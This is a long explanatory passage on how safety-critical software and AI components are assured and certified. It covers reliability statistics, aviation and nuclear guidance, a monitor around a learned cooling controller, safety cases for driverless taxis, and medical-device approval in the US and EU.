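The one-in-a-billion target didn't cover software faults when Littlewood and Strigini wrote. The certification guidance they quote set no numerical limit for software errors, because its writers had examined the available ways of estimating their probability and didn't trust the results enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

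Aviation regulators instead set how rigorously developers have to work. On a large passenger aircraft, software that could cause a catastrophic failure has to meet level A, the strictest assurance level. In many small aircraft, the same failure may call for only level C, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, a European body that writes technical aviation standards.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the usual process for critical systems. Engineers describe the system's surroundings and what it should do there, look for ways it could cause harm, and write safety requirements to prevent them. After checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, they write a detailed specification and verify that the finished system meets it. Developers also keep records that link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that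 check it, so an inspector can see why any line of code exists.

This process has a very good record in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. The weak point is the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, a hazard the designers hadn't properly dealt with.

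Critical systems also have backups, so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. If two shutdown systems each fail on one in 10,000 demands, and fail independently, both will fail on one in 100 million. However, experiments have found that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some situations are hard for every team. Suppose two systems never fail on 99% of demands, but on the hard 1% each fails independently once in 100 times. Each still fails on one in 10,000 demands overall, but both fail on one in a million, which is 100 times as often as in the first example.

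Because of these limits, British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s set one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest rate to assume for safety-critical software. Testing can support a figure like that, but it takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, or seven months of continuous testing at ten minutes per emergency. Any further reduction in risk has to come from separate safety equipment.

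### Why machine learning fits badly

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026), a report that Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, explains how AI disrupts this process. Suppose a system has to find people in camera images. Engineers train it on examples because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels count as a person. The written requirement therefore stays vague, and the training examples become the real specification. If they include few people lying down, the system may learn a different rule from the one its engineers intended, and no design document would reveal it.

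Inspectors can still read the program that runs a neural network and prove that it won't crash. But the network's behaviour depends on its learned numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can match each one to a requirement. Testing has gaps too, because a network that is right about two similar images may be wrong about one in between. Correcting an error usually means retraining, which can change the answers to unrelated inputs, so developers have to repeat all their tests.

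These problems also undermine the argument from freedom from faults. Developers of conventional flight software can point to decades of success with the same methods, but Adelard considers it effectively impossible to remove every error from an AI component. The 90% in the earlier calculation would then fall close to zero, unless someone could show that the remaining errors were harmless. Adelard concludes that AI components can't currently match the reliability of conventional software.

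### Proposed answers in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to control data and training as carefully as they control code, an approach it calls learning assurance. For example, the developer of a camera system that helps pilots find the runway first defines the operating conditions, such as daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and a range of approach angles. The training images must cover all these conditions in realistic proportions and be labelled correctly. The developer records how the training worked and keeps a separate set of images for the final test.

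That test has to show that the system generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new images as on those it learned from. The system also has to be robust, so that a little glare or dirt on the lens doesn't change its answer. Finally, the developer checks that the trained model still behaves as expected on the aircraft's own computer.

Learning assurance can catch serious mistakes, such as a training set with no wet runways, but it can't by itself demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion hours. If the system makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent test images, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that its error rate is below one in 10,000 images. 30,000 video frames from ten landings are much weaker evidence than single images from 30,000 landings.

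#### Progress by December 2026

EASA's rules for AI are unfinished. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under their supervision. In June 2026, it released a draft that extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). The consultation on the draft closed in August.

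In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to particular areas of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such requirements. In a conference paper that month, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not the second.

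In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a committee to write a joint industry standard for developing and checking aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, is late. The committee wants regulators to accept it as a way to show that a system meets their rules.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December and still lists the standard as a draft, with a meeting due on 7 December. A supplement on reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027. EASA's 2025 proposal already refers to the draft, so further delays could make it harder for companies to prepare for the European rules.

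The US aviation regulator, the FAA, published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It is a plan for developing methods, and companies can't use it to gain approval. The roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, and favours gaining experience with low-risk applications first. The FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of them, so a learned component won't get a general approval of its own.

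### Autonomy and human oversight in nuclear power

Adelard's report is advice to ONR and doesn't create any rules. It sorts AI systems by how much they can do without a person:

| Level | What the AI does | Possible nuclear use | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Presents information without suggesting what to do | Summarising plant data | Noticing what it left out |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must accept | Recommending when to service a pump | Judging advice without knowing the reasons for it |
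| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed limits | Adjusting the flow through a pipe | Predicting when it will fail |
| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several systems | A vehicle that plans its own route around a site | Listing everything it might do |

Adelard recommends working out how to assure the three lower levels before attempting full autonomy.

How much human oversight a system needs depends on how dangerous its failure would be, how much it does by itself, and whether its interface shows operators enough to notice and understand a mistake. For most nuclear uses, Adelard considers it most realistic for a person to approve all decisions, or at least the key ones. For more critical uses, or while a new system is on trial, the AI might act only when asked.

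Oversight can fail even when a person has to approve every action. A company may buy an AI system so that less experienced staff can do a job, or so that the same staff can do more of it. The staff then have less knowledge or less time to catch the system's errors. They may also defer to it, as the radiologists in "Clinical trials of AI in health care" did when software gave them wrong suggestions.

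British nuclear regulation doesn't rule out AI, but an operator has to show that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, as it would for other equipment. The operator can show that a failure of the AI can't cause harm, or that other equipment would prevent the harm. It can also argue that the AI removes more risk than it adds, for example when a robot goes into a radioactive area in place of a person. Adelard expects that AI won't be an option for some highly critical functions.

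The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in 2024 that lists considerations for developers but doesn't authorise any particular use.

### A simple monitor around a learned component

One way to use a component that nobody can fully verify is to limit it with a component that engineers can verify. Suppose a nuclear site uses a learned controller to save electricity by varying the speed of the pumps that cool a pool of used fuel. The water must stay below 80°C. A separate monitor, built from simple conventional electronics, measures the water's temperature. If the water reaches 60°C, the monitor disconnects the controller and runs the pumps at full speed.

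The site now has to prove only that the water stays below 80°C whatever the controller does, not that the controller makes good decisions. This is true if the monitor always acts at 60°C and the pumps can always cool the pool before it warms by another 20°C. If the water can't warm by more than 5°C an hour with the pumps off, the cooling has at least four hours to take effect. Engineers can check these claims with ordinary physics and tests, without understanding the neural network.

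The failure rates also become practical to test. Suppose the controller lets the water reach 60°C once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails on one in 10,000 of those occasions. If nobody intervenes, the pool will overheat once in ten million hours, or about every 1,100 years. A few months of operation would give a rough check of the controller's rate, and about 30,000 simulated emergencies would support the monitor's.

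#### Where the design fails

The calculation assumes that the controller and the monitor fail independently. Suppose 1% of the controller's dangerous mistakes come from a faulty thermometer that the monitor also uses. The pool would then overheat about once in 100,000 hours, or every 11 years, so the monitor needs its own thermometer. Even without breaching the limit, the controller could also wear out the pumps by constantly changing their speed. They might then fail when the monitor switched them to full power.

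Many tasks don't have a limit as simple as a temperature. A monitor for the runway camera would have to detect when the camera had failed to recognise a runway, and if a simple program could do that, the aircraft wouldn't need the learned one. A second neural network could check the first, but somebody would then have to verify the second. Some models produce a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability. Software can also try to detect images unlike the training data, but this method depends on the same data, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily.

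The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. Pumps can run at full speed for days, but an aircraft a few metres above the runway can't stop and wait. The monitor could hand control to the pilot, who might have only seconds to work out what had gone wrong.

Monitoring is easier when people can check an answer before anyone uses it. A machine-learning system that proposes 1,000 layouts for a cooling system can still be valuable if 990 are useless, as long as a trusted calculation can identify the good ones. Similarly, EASA may not require formal qualification for an AI tool used in aviation if someone fully and independently checks its output.

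Tighter limits make monitoring easier but reduce the benefit of the learned component. If the monitor acted at 35°C, the learned controller might rarely run long enough to save much electricity. A safe limit is also not enough to justify using AI because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator could satisfy the same test. The site would still have to show that the learned controller was better than a conventional one. If an ordinary thermostat saved nearly as much electricity, the site would have little reason to accept the extra risk.

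## Safety cases: arguing from evidence to a claim of safety

The cooling pool in the previous section is safe only if several conditions hold. For example, the monitor must act at 60°C, and the pumps must then start. A safety case is a written argument that organizes such statements and gives the evidence for each, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the weak point. Engineers use five terms for its parts.

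| Term | Meaning | In the cooling-pool example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | A statement about the system that is either true or false | The water never reaches 80°C |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence and smaller claims to a larger claim | If the monitor acts at 60°C and the pumps then cool the pool, the water can't reach 80°C |
| Evidence | Test results, calculations or records that support a claim | The monitor worked in 30,000 simulated emergencies |
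| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without proving it | Nobody will put hotter fuel in the pool than the design allows |
| Defeater | A reason the argument may fail | The monitor and the controller share a faulty thermometer |

Britain developed safety cases mostly in response to disasters. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites, and operators later had to justify each plant's safety in writing. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended a safety case for every offshore installation, and this became law in 1992. Railway companies had to write safety cases from 1994, as privatisation split the network among many firms. In 2006 the government replaced the railway safety cases with a system for certifying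 how each company manages safety.

Reactors and oil platforms differ so much that no regulator could write detailed rules to suit them all, and operators know their own plants better than any inspector. An operator with a list of rules can also stop thinking about danger once it complies. A safety case instead requires the operator to explain why its plant is safe. Early safety cases were often long descriptions with the reasoning scattered through them. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose a more structured form, in which a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

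### A small safety case for a driverless taxi

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a rainy city. Its top claim is that the taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers on streets with speed limits of up to 40 miles an hour, in any weather except snow. Three smaller claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The taxi avoids serious crashes at least as well as a careful and competent driver | 20 million driverless miles in another city without a serious-injury crash, plus simulations and track tests | The two cities are similar enough |
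| If a part fails or conditions become unsuitable, the taxi stops somewhere safe | Engineers disconnected each sensor and computer in turn on a test track, and the taxi stopped safely every time | Parts rarely fail in combinations that nobody tested |
| The company finds and fixes new dangers before they cause serious harm | Auditors checked how quickly it fixed past faults and whether they came back | Staff report the problems they see |

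The argument is that a taxi can hurt people by driving badly, by breaking down or by meeting a danger that nobody foresaw, and that the three claims cover these possibilities. An assessor should ask whether the list leaves anything out, such as a hacker taking control of the taxi, which none of the three claims clearly covers. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the company state as a separate claim that the list is complete, so that somebody can challenge it.

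Suppose careful drivers have one serious-injury crash every six million miles. By the 3/n rule, 20 million miles without such a crash support a rate below one in 6.7 million miles, which is slightly better than the careful drivers' rate. But an assessor notices that the other city is in a desert, and that the taxis drove only 600,000 of those miles in heavy rain. This is a defeater for the first claim. Having no such crashes in 600,000 miles supports only a rate below one per 200,000 miles, and that limit is 30 times the careful drivers' rate.

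The company could collect more evidence, but it would need 18 million clean miles in heavy rain. It could also narrow the top claim to exclude heavy rain. That would be much quicker, but the safety case would then depend more on the second claim, because a taxi caught in a sudden storm would have to stop somewhere safe. The engineers have tested this only with broken parts, so they would need to run more track tests to cover storms.

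### How doubt adds up

An assessor who is 95% confident in a claim expects to be wrong about such claims one time in twenty. Suppose the assessor has this much confidence in each of the taxi's three claims, and that the doubts are independent. The chance that all three claims are true is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

If the assessor is also only 95% sure that the three claims are enough to establish the top claim, confidence in the whole argument falls to about 81%.

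The doubts may not be independent, since one careless team could have produced all the evidence. The chance that all three claims are true is 95% if the doubts overlap completely and 85% if they never overlap. For three claims, the worst case is therefore only slightly below the figure for independent doubts. A real safety case can have hundreds of claims. With 20 independent claims at 95% each, the chance that all are true is only 36%. To be 95% confident in all 20, the assessor would need 99.7% confidence in each.

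These figures measure confidence in the argument, not how often the taxi will crash. The taxi could be safe even if one of the claims were false, but the safety case would no longer show that it is. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. The arithmetic is probably more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to approve the taxi.

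### Arguing about a component that learns

The taxi's first claim depends partly on a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues published the University of York's method for such components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). In each of its six stages, the developers do the engineering and write part of the safety case.

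1. In the scoping stage, engineers start from the dangers of the whole vehicle and work out what the component must do. If the taxi has to stop for people on a crossing, the network might have to detect them from 50 metres away.
2. They turn this into safety requirements that they can test on a model, such as the largest acceptable error in a pedestrian's position. Other requirements cover robustness.
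3. In the data stage, they decide what the images must include and check that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. They train candidate models, choose one using the developers' test set and record the reasons for their choices.
5. In verification, they test the chosen model against the safety requirements using the images kept back from its developers. They may also prove some of its properties mathematically.
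6. In deployment, they install the model in the taxi, test it with the other parts and plan how the taxi will detect conditions that break the assumptions.

A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. If the network misses wheelchair users in stage five, the cause may be too few images of them in stage three, or a requirement in stage two that mentioned only people on foot.

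Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance. AMLAS adds an explicit argument from the dangers of the whole vehicle down to the training images. But if the engineers miss a danger in the first stage, it will probably be missing from all the later ones.

AMLAS also works best when the component has a distinct job. Some newer cars use a single AI model for the entire driving task, so there may be no separate pedestrian detector to write requirements for. Japan raised concerns about these "end-to-end" systems with the UN's experts in October 2026, according to document summaries from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It said that there is limited visibility into how the systems make decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the causes of accidents are difficult to find.

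#### A standard for the whole vehicle

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety case of an entire autonomous vehicle. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety standards organisation, first published it in 2020, and the engineer Philip Koopman led much of the drafting. It lists subjects that a safety case has to cover, from sensors and maintenance to the behaviour of passengers, along with many examples of hazards and common mistakes. Developers have to address the required items or justify leaving them out. The lists give developers ready-made defeaters, many of which a small company might not have thought of. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate.

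UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds on the road. If the developer claims that the taxi leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of space, one indicator could be how often it passes closer than that.

Choosing a good indicator is difficult. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of several indicators on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports an AUC of 0.883 for how well the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving. That is a good score, but cars are always close together when they crash. It is harder to determine what a developer needs to know, which is whether a fleet that keeps its distance will have fewer crashes next year.

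### The UN rules of June 2026

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions. Regulation 185, which is still in its objection period, is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, each of which decides whether to write it into law. A country that finds it can't do so would explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

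Both versions require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning the procedures and staff it uses to find and control risks from the first design to the end of the vehicle's life. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, mentions periodic independent audits by people inside and outside the company. Such an audit would supply evidence for the third claim in the taxi's safety case.

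The manufacturer then has to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, notes that none of these is sufficient alone. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but the manufacturer has to show that the results are credible, for example by repeating some track tests in the simulator. If the real taxi needs 24 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 20, the real taxi would hit a pedestrian in a test where the simulated one stops two metres short.

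In the safety case, the manufacturer uses all this evidence to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, the standard discussed in "Deciding how safe and how beneficial is enough".

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Some events also need a follow-up report within 30 days, as Bennett Jones explains. Vehicles must record safety data and allow automated driving to be shut off remotely. The rules also assume that the software doesn't learn while it drives. If it did, the evidence in the safety case would describe an earlier version of the system.

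#### Why there are few fixed tests

A fixed test works well for brakes, because a car that stops in time on a dry track today will very probably do so tomorrow. Automated driving has to handle far more varied conditions. Ten kinds of weather, ten levels of light, 20 road layouts and 30 things that other road users might do make 60,000 combinations, even at a single speed. The EU's 2022 rules (EUR-Lex) cite the complexity of automated driving as the reason for supplementing tests with the manufacturer's own safety documents. A developer could also tune its software to a published test, much as AI models can memorise leaked exam questions.

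Software updates are another reason to use safety cases. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval is poorly suited to vehicles whose behaviour changes after each update. A manufacturer can revise its safety case with every update, but this only helps if somebody checks the revision.

The drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach makes the rules vaguer. One requirement in the draft is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the draft gives no number for how often the system may fail to meet it. Sidley contrasts the draft with American vehicle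 standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparing a system with a hypothetical careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria for judging the comparison.

Two assessors could therefore reach different decisions about the same car. Places that apply Regulation 185 will recognise one another's approvals, so a car that passes a lenient assessor can be sold widely. Guidance on applying the rules went to the forum in November 2026, and covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence for each requirement. The forum's experts have also set up workshops where countries can compare interpretations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations around the world, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

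#### What an assessor does

The assessor works for the approval authority under Regulation 185, or is someone a government designates under the technical regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The assessor reviews the safety management system and the safety case, and checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the conditions the vehicle could reasonably be expected to meet. The assessor also judges whether the simulator and test tracks were suitable, and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

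The assessor can then run confirmatory tests, which check the safety case but are far too few to replace it. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor chooses tests based on how the system works, where it will operate and what the manufacturer claims in the safety case. Tests can take place in simulation, and can cover situations within the operating conditions, at their edge or outside them.

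A good confirmatory test for the taxi that no longer drives in heavy rain would be a storm that starts halfway through a trip. If the taxi stopped in a tunnel or kept driving, that one test would be enough to show a serious fault in the second claim. The assessor would learn much less from seeing it pull over safely, because the taxi might still fail on another street.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no official has to read a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and has listed safety cases as a possible chapter. The comment period runs until July 2027.

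### Cases written to persuade

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, prepared mainly by the manufacturer BAE Systems for the Ministry of Defence and completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers.

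The people responsible assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. A careful analysis could have found the fire risk, which came from a design that was decades old.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it, along with complacency, the main danger in assurance. It could easily affect the taxi company. Its engineers have spent years on the car and believe in it, the launch date is close, and their task is to write a document that concludes the taxi is safe. They could produce a misleading case without lying, simply by ending their search once they have enough favourable evidence.

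Consumer Reports expects the problem to be worse where manufacturers certify themselves. It warns that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a "documentation exercise". "Who checks the evidence before approval" covers how independent assessors need to be.

There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, a criticism made in 2011 by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Governments usually introduced safety cases after a disaster, along with new regulators, better equipment and more inspections, so if accidents then fell, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, and its developers mainly follow set guidelines instead of writing a separate safety argument for each product. So safety cases aren't the only way to make a dangerous technology safe.

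#### Three ways for AI assurance to go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases but think that AI assurance can fail in three ways. They wrote mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models, but assurance for a driverless taxi or a medical tool can fail in the same ways.

One mistake is to address the wrong risks. They criticise AI companies' and governments' commitments for focusing on malicious users and extreme disasters while neglecting ordinary harm from systems that are only fairly good. They also warn against examining the algorithm without the people and organisations around it. A safety case for the taxi's software could be flawless and still miss the remote worker who wrongly tells the taxi to pass a school bus.

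A safety case can also rely on techniques that are too weak for the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, give very low confidence because nobody has a good theory for generalizing from the tested cases to the rest. They argue that more effort with the same methods won't close the gap between an everyday product and a critical one. A simple monitor around the learned component, as described in the aviation section, may help where more testing can't.

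The last is to communicate badly. A safety case can run to thousands of pages, which a hospital manager or a city council won't read. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators write a short summary of why the system is safe, how confident they are and under what conditions the conclusion holds. In the taxi's summary, the most important sentence would be the one about heavy rain.

### Looking for reasons the argument fails

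Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more likely to be used. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, is also meant to make people look for danger. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim, argument or piece of evidence. Before the case is finished, the developer has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Defeaters stay on file, so a later assessor with the same worry can see how the developer answered it.

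The assessor treats evidence similarly, asking whether a result that fits the claim would be just as likely if the claim were false. The taxi, for example, drove 600,000 miles in heavy rain without a crash. If it crashes as rarely as a careful driver, once in six million miles, the chance of such a record is 90%. If it crashes twice as often, the chance is still 82%. Although the record fits the claim, it barely helps the assessor distinguish a safe taxi from a dangerous one.

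The developer also has to separate what it measured from what it wants to conclude. If a simulated taxi hit nobody in 5,000 scenarios, it follows that the taxi won't hit people on real streets only if the simulator is realistic and the scenarios are the right ones. Writing out these assumptions makes them easier to challenge.

Someone can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. One would have been useful for the Nimrod, because anyone assigned to explain how the aircraft could catch fire would have had a reason to look at the fuel pipes. A counter-case by the taxi company's own engineers would be weaker than one by a rival or a cyclists' group, though outsiders would need access to the company's data.

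These are good answers to confirmation bias, but they don't address Leveson's complaint about evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 and recommend it from experience, without a study showing that it prevents accidents. Such a study would take decades. A quicker test would be to plant known errors in some safety cases and see whether reviewers find more of them when they have to write defeaters. No method can produce a defeater that nobody thinks of. The best argument for safety cases is the more modest one that they record what the developer believed and why, which other people can check before an accident as well as after.

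### Arguing for benefit

A developer could also put a claim of benefit at the top of a safety case, because its structure isn't limited to safety. Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term "assurance case". MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a body that writes guidelines for vehicle software, treats personal transport as a service and includes a claim structure for public services in general. Developers of health software in England already have to write a clinical safety case for the NHS, which covers harm to patients but doesn't have to show that the software helps them.

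In a benefit case for the stroke tool, the developer might claim that more patients are alive and independent three months after a stroke with the tool than under current care. The developer could support this with three smaller claims: the tool spots strokes that doctors would otherwise treat late, doctors act on its warnings, and earlier treatment prevents disability. Suppose 100 patients would otherwise be treated late, the tool flags 80 of them, doctors act on 60 of the warnings, and earlier treatment prevents disability in one in ten of the patients who receive it. Six patients then benefit, or two if doctors act on only 20 warnings. All three claims can be true while the benefit is too small to notice, so a benefit case must also show how large each effect is.

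The argument also needs a comparator, so an obvious defeater is that a newly hired specialist would have caught the same strokes. A randomised trial can test the top claim directly, but the developer would have to revisit the claim whenever ordinary care improved.

A benefit case for driverless taxis would need evidence about which trips they replace, and separate claims for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers.

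A safety case for AI Consult, the Kenyan clinics' software, would have good evidence that clinicians keep better records, but only weak evidence for the next claim, that patients recover more often as a result.

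## Who checks the evidence before approval

The company that writes a safety case usually profits if others accept it, so someone else may need to check it. A conformity assessment is a formal check that a product meets legal or technical requirements. Depending on the sector and the risk, the law may leave this check to the maker, a private certifier or a regulator. Independent laboratories can also test a product, with or without a legal role.

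### Four kinds of assessor

| | Access | Skill | Cost and speed | Conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker declares that it complies | Complete | Knows the product best | Cheapest and fastest | Profits from a pass |
| A private certifier | Whatever the law and the contract provide | Sees many similar products, but quality varies | The maker pays, and waits months or longer | The maker chooses it and can take its business elsewhere |
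| A regulator | Can demand records | Strong on the rules, often short of specialists | Taxes and industry fees pay, and the review takes months | No stake in sales, but may face political pressure |
| An independent laboratory | Often only the finished product | Strong in its own kind of test | Someone has to fund the test, which is quick to repeat | Depends on who funds it |

The assessors with the best access tend to have the most to gain if a system passes. But outside funding isn't always a problem. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which studied Waymo's crashes, and they save money when cars crash less.

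Self-declaration is reasonable when a fault would do little harm and users would soon notice it. In Britain, makers of medical devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, can register them without anyone else reading the evidence. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission on AI in British health care found that many AI products are on the market this way, and that their risks and benefits are poorly understood as a result. It thinks some may need more than self-registration. In the commission's earlier research, 61% of respondents said current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

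### A stroke tool in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US and has three main routes to market for those that need its review. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, De Novo is for new kinds of device with a low or moderate risk, and the 510(k), named after a section of the law, is for devices similar to one already on sale. About 19 in 20 AI devices have used the 510(k).

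Viz.ai's ContaCT was the first stroke-warning tool of its kind, so it had no similar device to be compared with and went through De Novo in 2018. Viz.ai tested it on 300 stored brain scans against the judgement of two specialists. It found about 88% of the blocked arteries and correctly ignored about 90% of the other scans. Viz.ai also showed that the tool could alert a specialist sooner than usual practice did, but the company didn't have to show that patients were less disabled afterwards.

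A company with a similar tool can now take the 510(k) route:

1. It chooses an older device to compare its tool with, called the predicate, and describes an intended use that matches.
2. It sends the FDA a file on how the software works, how the company built and tested it, how it resists hackers and what the label will say. In the 2025 financial year the standard fee was $24,335, compared with $540,783 for premarket approval.
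3. FDA staff check within about 15 days that the file is complete. A lead reviewer then reads it, with help from engineers, statisticians and doctors.
4. By about day 60, the reviewer either settles small points informally or sends a list of questions. The clock stops while the company answers, for up to 180 days.
5. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, leaving out the time the company spent on its answers.

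The clinical evidence is usually a test on stored, specialist-labelled scans from several hospitals. FDA reviewers read the company's results and don't normally run the software. The company has to show that its tool is as safe and effective as the predicate, which is a weaker claim than saying it benefits patients.

Critics of the 510(k) process worry that small losses in accuracy can add up over a long chain of tools, each compared with an earlier one. If the first tool catches 90% of strokes, and each later one can be two percentage points worse than the one before it without anyone noticing, the fifth tool after the first could catch only 80%. The FDA has partly guarded against this by setting testing requirements for every tool of this type.

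These decisions will soon matter more in Britain. Health Tech World's *UK and US regulators forge new collaboration on medtech and AI* reports that Britain plans to give faster market access to devices that came through any of the three American routes. That avoids paying for the same review twice, but a mistake by the FDA could then affect British patients too.

### The same tool in the European Union

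In the EU, a private or semi-public organisation called a notified body does most of the checking. National authorities decide which organisations can do this work, and the device maker chooses one and pays it.

The maker first works out the product's risk class. In EU guidance, one example of class III, the highest, is software that analyses images to guide acute stroke treatment. A company might argue that a tool that only alerts a doctor belongs in a lower class. The US puts that alert tool in the middle of its three classes.

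The maker then submits technical documents, a report on the clinical evidence and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The notified body reads them and visits the maker to inspect its quality management system, the procedures it uses to design, test and correct its products. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The maker then signs a declaration that the tool complies with the law, adds the CE mark and can sell it throughout the EU. The process often takes more than a year.

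The clinical report must show that a blocked artery on a scan indicates a stroke that needs treatment, that the software detects the blockage accurately, and that it works for the intended patients and doctors. For a class III device, the law requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study with human subjects, with some exceptions.

EU law also requires a clinical benefit, but a better diagnosis can count as one. A stroke tool could therefore satisfy either system without a trial that measured disability. Approval shows that someone other than the maker has examined the evidence, but a hospital still has to check whether that evidence concerned patients' health or a surrogate measure.

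A company can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it has to disclose earlier applications. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one, but notified bodies still depend on fees from the companies they assess.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records and automatic logs, give users clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve adequate accuracy and security.

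These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems, but the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

| Type of system | Example | When the high-risk duties start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | Software that ranks emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
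| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The stroke tool | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | A robot arm in a factory | Most don't apply directly, because machinery law will set the requirements |
| AI in vehicles and aircraft | A driverless taxi | Most don't apply directly, because the sectors' own laws set the requirements |

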